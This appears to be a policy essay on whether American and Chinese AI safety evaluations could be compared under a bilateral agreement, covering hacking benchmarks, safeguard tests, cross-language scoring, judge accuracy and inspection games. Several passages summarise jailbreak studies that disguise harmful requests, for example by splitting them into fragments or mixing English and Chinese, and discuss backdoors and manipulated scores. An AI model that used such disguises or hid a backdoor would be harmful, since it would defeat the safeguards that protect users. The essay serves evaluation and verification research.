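For the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI used the American models through cloud services, as a paying customer would, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It warned that tests on Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for safeguards. Testing a downloaded copy is a realistic way to measure what a criminal could do with one, but it is less informative about the developer's app, which may have filters. Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, CAISI treats its results as only a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

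CAISI used two versions of the American models. It measured ability with their outer filters switched off, and safeguards with the public versions, which had the filters on. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters for both measurements.

Each choice is sensible by itself. But side by side, the results make American models look better both at hacking and at refusing to hack, although no single version earned both scores. The version with the highest hacking score is not available to the public. An agreement would have to specify which version to test, which might be the unfiltered one for a limit on ability and the public one for a minimum standard for safeguards.

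### Shanghai's tests of American models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models, including Chinese models and several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The tests covered seven risks, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, and models copying themselves to other computers. For each risk, the lab set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with monitoring. One between the lines needs stronger protections, and one past the red line should not be developed or released further until its makers have reduced the risk.

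No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking, but most crossed the one for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 has no such lines to mark when a model is too capable. It ranks the model against others and describes higher scores on its capability benchmarks as better. Shanghai AI Lab used one of the same hacking benchmarks, Cybench, but subtracted each score from one and called the result a safety score. A high score for an American model therefore counts as a lead under CAISI's approach but as a risk under Shanghai AI Lab's. The Shanghai approach is closer to what negotiators would need for an agreement, because a limit on capability is a line of this kind.

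In the laboratory's February 2026 update, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 32 simulated hacking targets, giving each model up to five attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. A Chinese laboratory and the US government have therefore both found that American models led in hacking, though they used different tests and had different reasons to care about the result.

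The Shanghai figures are inconsistent. According to the text, no model solved any of the three tasks with up-to-date defences, but the table shows Claude, GPT-5.2 and a Chinese model solving one each. These tasks make up a fifth of the score. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, so Claude still leads but GPT-5.2 is barely ahead of Qwen3-max.

The findings also became outdated quickly. In February, Liu and colleagues found that no model could complete an attack that moved from one part of a network into another. Five months later, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten tries, and the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. The tests are different, but an agreement that set a limit based on the February result would probably have been out of date by summer.

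Other Chinese researchers are building tests too. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a framework for evaluating frontier risks. The team includes researchers from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### One DeepSeek model, tested in both countries

DeepSeek's R1-0528 is the best case for a direct comparison, because CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab both tested it and used three of the same benchmarks.

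| Benchmark | Shanghai AI Lab (%) | CAISI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 69.7 | 81.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge across 14 subjects) | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The American testers gave the Chinese model a higher score than Shanghai AI Lab did every time, which is the opposite of what one would expect from national pride. Shanghai AI Lab might have had a motive to make a Chinese model look less dangerous, but that would not explain the low scores it reported in science and general knowledge. It also reported that R1-0528 had the highest Cybench score of all the models it tested, and a high score on that test means high risk.

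Differences in set-up are a likelier explanation. In the Shanghai test of Cybench, each model had one run at each task, with a limit of 30 messages. R1-0528 scored 25%, which means it solved ten of the 40 tasks. CAISI's 35.5% would be 14.2 tasks, so CAISI must have averaged several runs or used a different set of tasks. CAISI's 2026 evaluations had much looser limits, allowing agents up to 300 messages on ExploitBench and a million weighted tokens on another hacking benchmark. If its limits were similarly loose in 2025, that could account for much of the gap.

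The GPQA gap is harder to explain. It amounts to about 23 of the 198 questions, too many for chance. Shanghai AI Lab used the default settings of OpenCompass, a Chinese testing platform, and took some scores from the platform's existing leaderboard, whereas CAISI's later practice was to use the developer's recommended settings. The Shanghai table also gives the same GPQA score, 69.7, to DeepSeek-V3-0324, which lacks R1-0528's step-by-step reasoning. This tie seems odd because R1-0528 scored 86.7 on a mathematics contest and V3-0324 only 53.3. It may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong row.

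To settle the matter, the two teams would have to compare their settings and the model's answers, as the American and Singaporean teams did when their scores on school mathematics problems didn't match. R1-0528 is open-weight and all three benchmarks are public, so neither side would have to reveal anything sensitive. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab also both run agents on Inspect, a free testing program from the British institute.

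Here too, a model's rank depends on which models it is compared with. R1-0528 came first in the Shanghai hacking test, just ahead of Claude models and OpenAI's o4-mini, but it is behind GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss in CAISI's table. Both rankings can be right because the Shanghai test, which covered only models available by 10 July 2025, included none of those three.

Some Americans have seen a closer match than these numbers suggest. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks as similar to his company's. The remark is plausible, but Singer does not quote Clark or say which results he was comparing. Clark could have meant that both labs found the same kinds of danger. The R1-0528 figures support that claim, but not the much stronger one that both labs would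 give the same model the same score.

### What Chinese developers publish

Tests by a foreign government would matter less if developers reported their own results in full. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to figures from Concordia AI, an independent Chinese group, cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). This measure is lenient, because it would include a company that published results for one model and none for the next five. Concordia also helped Shanghai AI Lab write the framework behind the lab's yellow and red lines.

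A developer's safety practices can change quickly, as Z.ai's did in 2026. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, as CAISI noted under each heading of its evaluation. In August Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published scores on two hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench, and brought in outside security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

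In November, Z.ai staff joined Concordia in writing a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). CAISI's criticism may have influenced all this, but Z.ai already had reason to be careful because its model was much more dangerous.

The ExploitBench score is useful for an agreement because any government can check a developer's result on a public benchmark by running the same test once the weights are released. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, reproducing Z.ai's figures on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics contest. A Chinese company and the US government have therefore already agreed on some scores, although nobody had much to gain by lying about those tests.

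### Political narratives and an alleged backdoor

The most disputed part of CAISI's work concerns politics. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI measured how often the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528's, but 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier claim of four times as many narratives.

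Many American officials regard such results as a security matter. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek of covertly shaping answers to fit party propaganda, "as required by Chinese law". If the committee is right about the law, a Chinese regulator would demand answers that CAISI counts as faults, and technical work on the test will not reconcile the two governments' standards.

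The test also counts agreement with only one government's talking points, so an American model that repeated Washington's line on every question could still get a perfect score. A fairer version would include misleading claims from both governments and have people from several countries judge the answers. CAISI's finding could still be right, because the difference between Kimi K2's answers in Chinese and in English is hard to explain without some political influence on the model, whether from deliberate training or from the Chinese text it learned from.

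But the finding doesn't show whether a model helps people make pathogens. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation reported it alongside results on hijacking and jailbreaks, which gives Chinese officials a reason to dismiss the whole evaluation. CAISI's published evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political test, so they are a better template for any joint work by the two countries.

Chinese authorities have also made accusations. According to Xiao, the China National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao gives no technical details, and "backdoor vulnerability" could mean either a deliberate trap or an ordinary security flaw. Xiao lists the episode, along with American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment, as part of a cycle of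 retaliation that could undermine the dialogue.

Benchmark scores would not help much with this dispute. A backdoor might respond to one phrase in a billion, so a model that had one could score normally on every test. The fault could also be in the software around the model. To settle the dispute, China would have to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the problem, and Anthropic would have to let someone both sides trusted inspect its code. The same would apply if CAISI, whose duties include looking for backdoors in Chinese models, announced that it had found one.

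### Whether the evaluations serve competition

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that the United States could use safety talks to hold China back, Thorbecke reports. After the release of Kimi K3 in July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism", Xiao writes.

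The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. Its official duties include promoting American dominance of standards, and Lutnick presented its first evaluation as a contest with an adversary. CAISI's handling of filters also makes American models look better.

But its results are less partisan than its instructions. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It explained that GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in ability and price for a fair comparison. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and it ran the mathematics tests with instructions that Z.ai had recommended. Scores were 5–10% lower without them.

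The political incentives are also mixed. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios declared that it had "erased America's AI lead", according to Transformer. A week later, the joint British and American test put the model well behind the frontier in hacking, which probably calmed people in Washington more than it alarmed them. Transformer also mentions rumours of a plan to speed the release of American models that were no more capable than the best open Chinese ones. Under such a rule, American companies would want CAISI to give Chinese models high scores.

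CAISI's defenders usually answer the charge of bias by saying that it publishes its methods, so anyone who doubts a result can check it. This is true of much of its work, since GPQA, ExploitBench and CAISI's own collection of hacking puzzles are public. Z.ai can run GLM-5.2 on any of them, using the settings CAISI lists, and object if the numbers are wrong.

Chinese developers can't check the results that would matter most to an agreement. CAISI keeps its hijacking test, malicious hacking requests and biology questions private. It has good reasons for this, but Z.ai can't check a safeguards score without seeing the requests. DeepSeek can't check its PortBench score either, and that test showed one of the widest gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

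Access is also unequal. CAISI can download a Chinese model and run it however it likes. Shanghai AI Lab reached closed American models only through their vendors' services, so it could not repeat CAISI's tests of versions of those models with the filters switched off. China could check American reports on Chinese models much more easily than those on American models, but under an agreement it would care more about the reports on American models.

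ExploitBench looks like the easiest place to begin a joint check. CAISI, the British institute and Z.ai have all published scores on it, its 41 browser flaws are public, and anyone can download GLM-5.2. The Americans could start by explaining why they have given that model two different scores, 21.4% and 24%.

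## Whether a score means the same in English and Chinese

ExploitBench needs little translation, because a browser flaw is the same in both countries. But a safeguards test consists of requests and answers in ordinary language. The two governments would want it in both English and Chinese, since people can misuse a model in either.

A model could score worse in Chinese without being less safe in Chinese. Translation can make a realistic request look odd, which could change the model's response. For example, an American fraudster might ask for an email that seems to come from a bank, but a Chinese fraudster might prefer a text message. The automated judge could also make more mistakes in Chinese. And the two countries could disagree about which answers are harmful, though they would probably agree about the bank email.

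### What makes two scores comparable

Psychologists who give one questionnaire in several countries have long faced the same problem. They want measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups or languages. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI models tests designed for people, uses this definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

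Here X is the score, ξ is the trait the testers want to measure, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the score. In an AI test, g can be the language. The equation holds if equally safe models are equally likely to get any given score, whichever language the testers use.

Researchers usually check this in steps, with a simple model of how each question works:

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

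The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of a European survey, describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same trait in each group. A safeguards test would lack this if a model refused English requests because it detected danger, but refused Chinese ones because certain words triggered a crude filter. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

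Suppose true safety runs from 0 to 10, and a model's expected score is 40 + 5 × safety in English and 30 + 5 × safety in Chinese. The loadings are equal, so each extra unit of safety adds five points in both languages, and the governments could compare progress. But they could not compare levels, because the intercepts differ. A model with a safety of 8 would score 80 in English and 70 in Chinese, so with a pass mark of 75 it would pass in English and fail in Chinese. A single pass mark for both languages therefore needs scalar invariance, the most demanding of the three.

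A test can look sound overall even if some of its questions are flawed. Differential item functioning occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. It is uniform if the question is harder by the same amount at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the question also separates strong from weak test-takers less sharply in one group. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, a medical study, links the uniform kind to a different intercept and the non-uniform kind to a different loading.

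### How school tests deal with translation

The best-known attempt to solve the problem is PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs it and prepared the 2022 questions in both English and French. Countries were supposed to make two independent translations and have a third person reconcile them, and a separate team then checked the result. About a third of the questions were open-ended, and for each of these, at least two people graded some or all of the answers.

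After the test, statisticians looked for questions that were unexpectedly hard or easy in particular countries or languages. They usually gave such a question a separate difficulty value for that group. The question then no longer helped to compare the group with others, but it still made the group's own score more precise. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports that in 115 of the 125 groups, over 85% of the mathematics questions kept their international values. The worst case was reading in Viet Nam, where almost 40% of the questions needed separate values. The OECD could not link those scores firmly to the international scale, and published them with a warning.

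The United States and China could copy much of this. Experts could prepare the questions in both English and Chinese from the start, so that neither country would have to use a translation of the other's test. The two countries could also agree in advance not to compare scores if more than a certain share of the questions worked differently in the two languages.

The statistical check would be harder to copy for AI tests. PISA can estimate how a question performs because hundreds of thousands of students take the test. There are only a few dozen leading AI models, and many are closely related.

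### Translated questions in AI benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, got around the shortage by testing about a hundred small models, each with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. Both sets included Chinese.

A model may do worse in Chinese because it is less capable in the language. To separate this from changes in the difficulty of the questions themselves, the researchers put each language on the same scale as English, using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then checked which of the remaining questions had become easier or harder. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions had shifted significantly. In the least affected languages,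 the figures were 34% and 21%, so those for Chinese were at least that high.

PISA used separate values for fewer than 15% of the mathematics questions in most groups. The two methods are too different for an exact comparison, but translated AI benchmarks seem to have more problems than PISA. This isn't surprising, since PISA's organisers spend years checking the questions.

The shifts were also large. On the affected questions, a model's 50% chance of answering correctly would change by about 38 percentage points. The effect on the total score depends on whether the questions became harder or easier. If 30 questions out of 100 all became that much harder, a model that had been getting half of them right would lose about 11 points. If 15 became harder and 15 became easier, its score would stay about the same. Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating or removing the affected questions,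 so that the total at least wouldn't depend on the shifts happening to cancel out.

Some safety questions are also hard to translate because they depend on their exact wording. To check whether a model is too cautious, testers ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an hour at an airport. The usual Chinese phrase for passing time doesn't mention killing, so a good translation no longer sounds dangerous. *CSSBench* (2026), a test of small models in Chinese, adds that sensitive topics differ between the two languages. Its developers used a model to rewrite translated questions into natural Chinese and to write new ones that refer to politics indirectly.

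### When the judge is less accurate in one language

Even perfectly translated questions can produce misleading scores if the automated judge is less accurate in one language. In an invented example, a model gives 2,000 answers each in English and Chinese, and 5% are harmful in each language. The English judge correctly labels 90% of the harmful answers and 98% of the harmless ones. The Chinese judge correctly labels 75% and 92%.

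| | English judge | Chinese judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, out of 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged, out of 1,900 | 38 | 152 |
| Total flagged, out of 2,000 | 128 | 227 |
| Measured failure rate | 6.4% | 11.4% |

The model seems almost twice as dangerous in Chinese as in English, although it is equally safe in both. Most of the gap comes from the Chinese judge marking safe answers as harmful. That judge also misses more harmful answers than the English one, which narrows the gap, but safe answers are so common that wrongly flagging 8% of them has a larger effect.

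The share of harmful answers that a judge catches is its sensitivity, and the share of good answers that it clears is its specificity. If these are known, the error can be corrected. The measured rate is made up of harmful answers caught and good answers wrongly flagged:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

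For English, the formula gives (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.044 / 0.88, or 5%. For Chinese, with the unrounded rate of 11.35%, it gives 0.0335 / 0.67, also 5%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges.

The correction has to use accuracy figures for the language being tested. If testers corrected the Chinese result with the English judge's accuracy, they would get 10.6%, more than twice the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, in which case using the same correction for both can rank them in the wrong order. An American–Chinese comparison would therefore need separate accuracy figures for each model in each language.

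Those figures come from people grading a sample of the same answers, and a small sample is not much use. If people graded 200 good Chinese answers and 100 harmful ones to measure the judge's accuracy, the corrected rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 11%. If they graded 2,000 good answers, the standard error would still be about 1.4 points. It would then be better to drop the judge and have people grade the 2,000 test answers directly, which would cut the standard error to half a point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes free software for calculating the uncertainty, so governments would have little excuse for omitting it.

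Some real judges perform worse than the invented Chinese judge. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven automated judges on Chinese answers to disguised harmful requests. The team, mostly from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and a security firm, wrote 538 requests and disguised them in 21 ways, for example by splitting a request into numbered fragments. Four Chinese models answered all of them. Other AI models labelled the answers, and experts checked samples. The seven judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones.

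If a model's true failure rate were 5%, the judge that caught the fewest unsafe answers would report about 4%, and the one that caught the most about 15%. Another judge, PolyGuard, flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones, so a higher failure rate from it would suggest a safer model. These judges would probably do better on undisguised requests. Yang and colleagues tested them only in Chinese, so the results don't show that judges are worse in Chinese than in English.

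In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models grade matching material in 25 languages and measured how often each model reached the same verdict across languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger models were not clearly more consistent, though combining several judges improved consistency.

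The judge in the Network's ten-language exercise also performed worse in Mandarin than in English. Vij and colleagues noted that models sometimes gave a warning in Mandarin and then part of the harmful instructions anyway, which may explain the difference.

### What recent multilingual tests have found

Much of the concern about language goes back to 2023, when researchers found that GPT-4 would answer harmful requests in languages with little training text, although it refused the same requests in English. *PowerBench* (2026) cites this finding, but it is now mostly of historical interest for an American–Chinese comparison, because the models are several generations old and Chinese was never short of training text.

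*All Languages Matter* (2023) is still relevant for its method. It started largely from Chinese safety questions, removed those tied to Chinese culture, and had professionals translate 2,800 of the rest into nine other languages. The United States and China could do the same with questions from each side.

A more recent experiment compares English and Chinese directly. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split harmful requests into two parts: what the user wants the model to produce, such as a script, and what it is for, such as breaking into a database. They translated one part, both or neither into Chinese and left the rest of each sentence in English. The table shows how often four models gave unsafe answers to the same 190 requests.

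| Model | All in English | Both parts in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1% | 23.7% |

If an agreement allowed a failure rate of 5%, Gemini and DeepSeek would both pass in English and fail when parts of the sentences were in Chinese. But DeepSeek gave only 4 unsafe answers in English and 11 with the Chinese parts, so the difference could partly be chance. A sentence that mixes two languages may also confuse a model more than ordinary Chinese would. The experiment is better evidence that wording can change a score than that models are less safe in Chinese.

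The choice of automated judge also affected the scores. In a pilot study, switching judges raised Gemini's measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. In the main experiment, the two judges agreed much more closely, and each matched human graders on about 96% of a sample of 185 answers. Automated judges can therefore grade well, but testers cannot assume that they do without checking.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation. It covered ten countries, with one language each, but not China. Native speakers helped select requests based on local crimes, such as a Korean fraud involving housing deposits. An attacking model then disguised the requests, producing 450 for each country. The study tested 37 models.

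Differences between models were often much larger than differences between countries. Among the ten leading models, at least 96% of attacks on Mistral Large 3 succeeded in every country, while no more than 10% of those on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in any, a gap too large for any plausible translation error to reverse. But Grok 4.20 was the second most resistant model in the United States, where 3.1% of attacks on it succeeded, and the fifth in Spain, where 48.2% did. The success rate against Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the only Chinese model among the ten, ranged from 7.1% in the United States to 40.4% in the United Arab Emirates.

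Because each country had its own language and requests, nobody can tell how much of these gaps is due to language. The automated judge also agreed with people on only 82.9% of the answers they checked. The results support using a test in an agreement to tell very weak safeguards from strong ones, but not to tell a 5% failure rate from an 8% one.

Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and some looked safe because they could not follow the request. Fewer than 35% of the attacks succeeded against seven of the models, but four of those seven gave irrelevant answers more often than proper refusals. Testers should count irrelevant answers separately, because otherwise a model with very poor Chinese could pass a Chinese safeguards test. This is unlikely to matter for the leading American and Chinese models, since the ten leading models hardly ever gave irrelevant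 answers.

Chinese differs most clearly from other languages on political questions. *PowerBench* cites a 2026 study by Pan and Xu, who found that models from China refuse questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. CAISI likewise found that Kimi K2 repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives more in Chinese than in English. In *PowerBench*'s own test of 22 models, which left out Chinese politics, models refused requests in Chinese about as often as they did on average across eight languages. Leaving politics out of a shared test would probably remove much of the difference between the languages.

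### What each country counts as harm

It would also remove the widest disagreement about harm. China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

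The closest Western equivalent is AILuminate, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the paper *AILuminate*, with 12 categories of hazard. The test already exists in Chinese, as well as English and French, and MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language.

| Subject | Chinese standard | AILuminate |
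|---|---|---|
| Violence | Promoting violence, terrorism or extremism | Violent crimes |
| Discrimination | Nine types, including ethnicity, gender and occupation | Hate |
| Privacy | Privacy and personal information | Privacy |
| Reputation | Defaming someone's reputation or honour | Defamation |
| Intellectual property | Infringing others' rights | Intellectual property |
| Sexual content | Promoting obscenity or pornography | Sexual content, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation |
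| Health | Endangering someone's physical or mental health | Suicide and self-harm |
| Political order | Subverting state power, separatism, harming the national image | No equivalent |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Not named | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Hacking | Not named | Partly covered by non-violent crimes |

The two lists overlap more than the political differences suggest. The AI Alliance, an industry group, says AILuminate focuses on activities that are illegal in most jurisdictions, and many of them are illegal in China too. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an American translation of an earlier draft of the standard, notes that several of the standard's risks, such as bias and disclosure of personal data, are widely recognised abroad.

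A common test could probably include clear cases of incitement to violence, ethnic hatred, encouragement of self-harm and exposure of a private person's data. Defamation and copyright would be harder to include because national laws differ.

Testers who use the same category may still grade the same answer differently. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers. The model translated it accurately, but the researchers marked the answer unsafe because it had no health warning. Many American testers would probably accept it, although both countries want to protect people's health.

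The pass marks differ too. Under the Chinese standard, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. AILuminate compares a model's rate of violating answers with that of a reference system. In the demonstration version for Chinese, MLCommons graded a model "Good" if its rate was between half and one and a half times the reference rate, and "Fair" if it was higher than that but no more than three times the reference rate. A model with 5% violating answers would pass in China, but it would get only "Fair" from MLCommons if the reference rate were 2%.

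China also requires more test questions on the subjects it emphasizes. Developers need at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on endangering someone's health. They also need at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, including some on China's political system and history. So China, like the United States, worries about models that refuse too much, and this would be a less contentious subject for joint work.

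The last two rows of the table matter most for a security agreement. The Chinese standard does not name pathogens, chemical weapons or hacking, though its clauses on terrorism and national security could cover some of them. This doesn't mean that China is indifferent to these dangers, since the standard is mainly for services that can influence public opinion, and Shanghai AI Lab tests for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. Negotiators seeking common ground on these dangers should start from the lab's framework and CAISI's tests rather than the standard.

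The translators of the standard point out that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". They used "safety" in their English title, but the standard's own English title uses "security".

### Limiting shared tests to hacking, biology and chemistry

MacCarthy and Schonander's short list for joint work consists mainly of cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A shared test suite limited to hacking, biology and chemistry would avoid most political disagreements, and its questions would probably translate a little better. Dhar and colleagues measured how similar the difficulty rankings of questions were across the languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. With their simplest statistical model, the figure was 0.65 for science and medicine and 0.56 for other subjects.

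The case for treating English and Chinese scores as equivalent is strongest for tests of hacking ability. A program can check whether a model has found a hidden string, so no judge has to read the answer. The computer under attack also responds to the same commands whatever language the testers use. Testers could also give the instructions in both languages and keep the higher score, because a limit on capability applies to the most a model can do.

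A test of safeguards should count the result from whichever language produces more failures, since anyone can translate a dangerous answer. An American company could not then excuse a weak result in Chinese by pointing to a good one in English. It would also matter less whether the English and Chinese scores are comparable. Each score would still have to be accurate, which requires reliable grading in both languages.

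Reliable grading is hardest to get in biology and chemistry. Zhou and colleagues used an AI model to check that their translated requests kept their meaning. Of the requests that reached this check, 39 of the 40 about hacking made it into the final experiment, but only 3 of the 17 about chemistry and biology did. For the other 14, the model repeatedly returned an empty reply, perhaps because of its own safeguards. A model that returns nothing for such requests is unlikely to be much use for grading the answers.

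People would have to do more of the work, and they would need to know the science, read both languages well and have permission to see dangerous material. Each government would probably want its own experts. The two sides would also have to agree on where textbook biology ends and dangerous help begins, which even specialists in the same country can dispute. The disagreement would be more about science than politics, so a joint session on sample answers might settle some of it, if the samples were safe to share.

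## Reasons and ways to manipulate the tests

Better translation and grading help only if both sides want accurate scores. Under an agreement, a government or company might prefer an inaccurate score, and would have to weigh the possible gain against the risk that the other side would notice.

### When cheating pays

An inspection game is a mathematical model of that choice. Researchers began building such models for arms control in the 1960s, according to a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), *Inspection Games*. In the simplest version, a party cheats if

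gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a government would gain 10 from secretly keeping a forbidden model and face a penalty of 40 if caught. Cheating is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 10/40, so the test has to catch more than 25% of violations to deter it. If the other government would impose the penalty only half the time, the expected penalty falls to 20 and the test has to catch more than 50%. If the gain were 50, no test could deter cheating, because the gain would exceed the penalty even if detection were certain.

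False alarms make deterrence harder, because a party that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) shows this with a model of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. In the example above, suppose the test wrongly fails compliant parties 10% of the time and they receive the same penalty as cheaters. Compliant parties then lose 4 on average, so cheating is worthwhile unless its expected penalty exceeds 14, which requires a detection rate above 35%. The test that caught half of violators in the earlier Bayes example would deter this government, but the manipulated version, which caught 20%, would not.

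Weissenberger also considers governments that would always comply and governments that would always violate. Checking only changes the behaviour of governments in between, which want to violate but can be deterred. If the other side is very likely to comply even without checks, it may be best not to check. Weissenberger assumes that inspectors stick to their announced plan, although they would be tempted to relax once the other side was complying.

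Deterring a violation takes much less monitoring than reliably catching one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development by two rival powers. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side detects the advance in time and the race resumes. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so 32% is not an estimate for any real agreement.

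The monitoring needed for deterrence also rises during the pause. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret project would need less time to catch up with the most capable systems built before the pause. In Gan's model, the two countries need about twice as much monitoring after two years as at the start.

Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

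### Why someone might want a false score

The most obvious motive is to make a model look safer. A company might want to release a model that would fail a properly run safeguards test, and its government might want to avoid the embarrassment of a failure. But a company could cheat without telling its government and keep the profit while its country bore most of the penalty, so a penalty large enough to deter the government might not deter the company.

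If an agreement capped AI capabilities, a developer would want inspectors to see a low hacking score, but it would still want the public to see a high one, for prestige and sales. Comparing the two scores would be an easy way to check for manipulation, but only while developers kept advertising their hacking scores.

A government might also want to make its rival's models look dangerous, for example to justify sanctions or more spending on its own models. When NIST published the results for Kimi K3, it included a chart of the most capable American and Chinese models over time, which people could use for either purpose. There is no evidence that CAISI manipulated those results. But a government with this motive could mislead people while reporting only accurate scores, by trying harder to bring out the full hacking ability of its rival's models than of its own.

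### Contamination

A score can also be wrong without anyone intending it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of how well AI models write software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The problems came from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data. OpenAI had one of its models question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the problem description and the correct fix.

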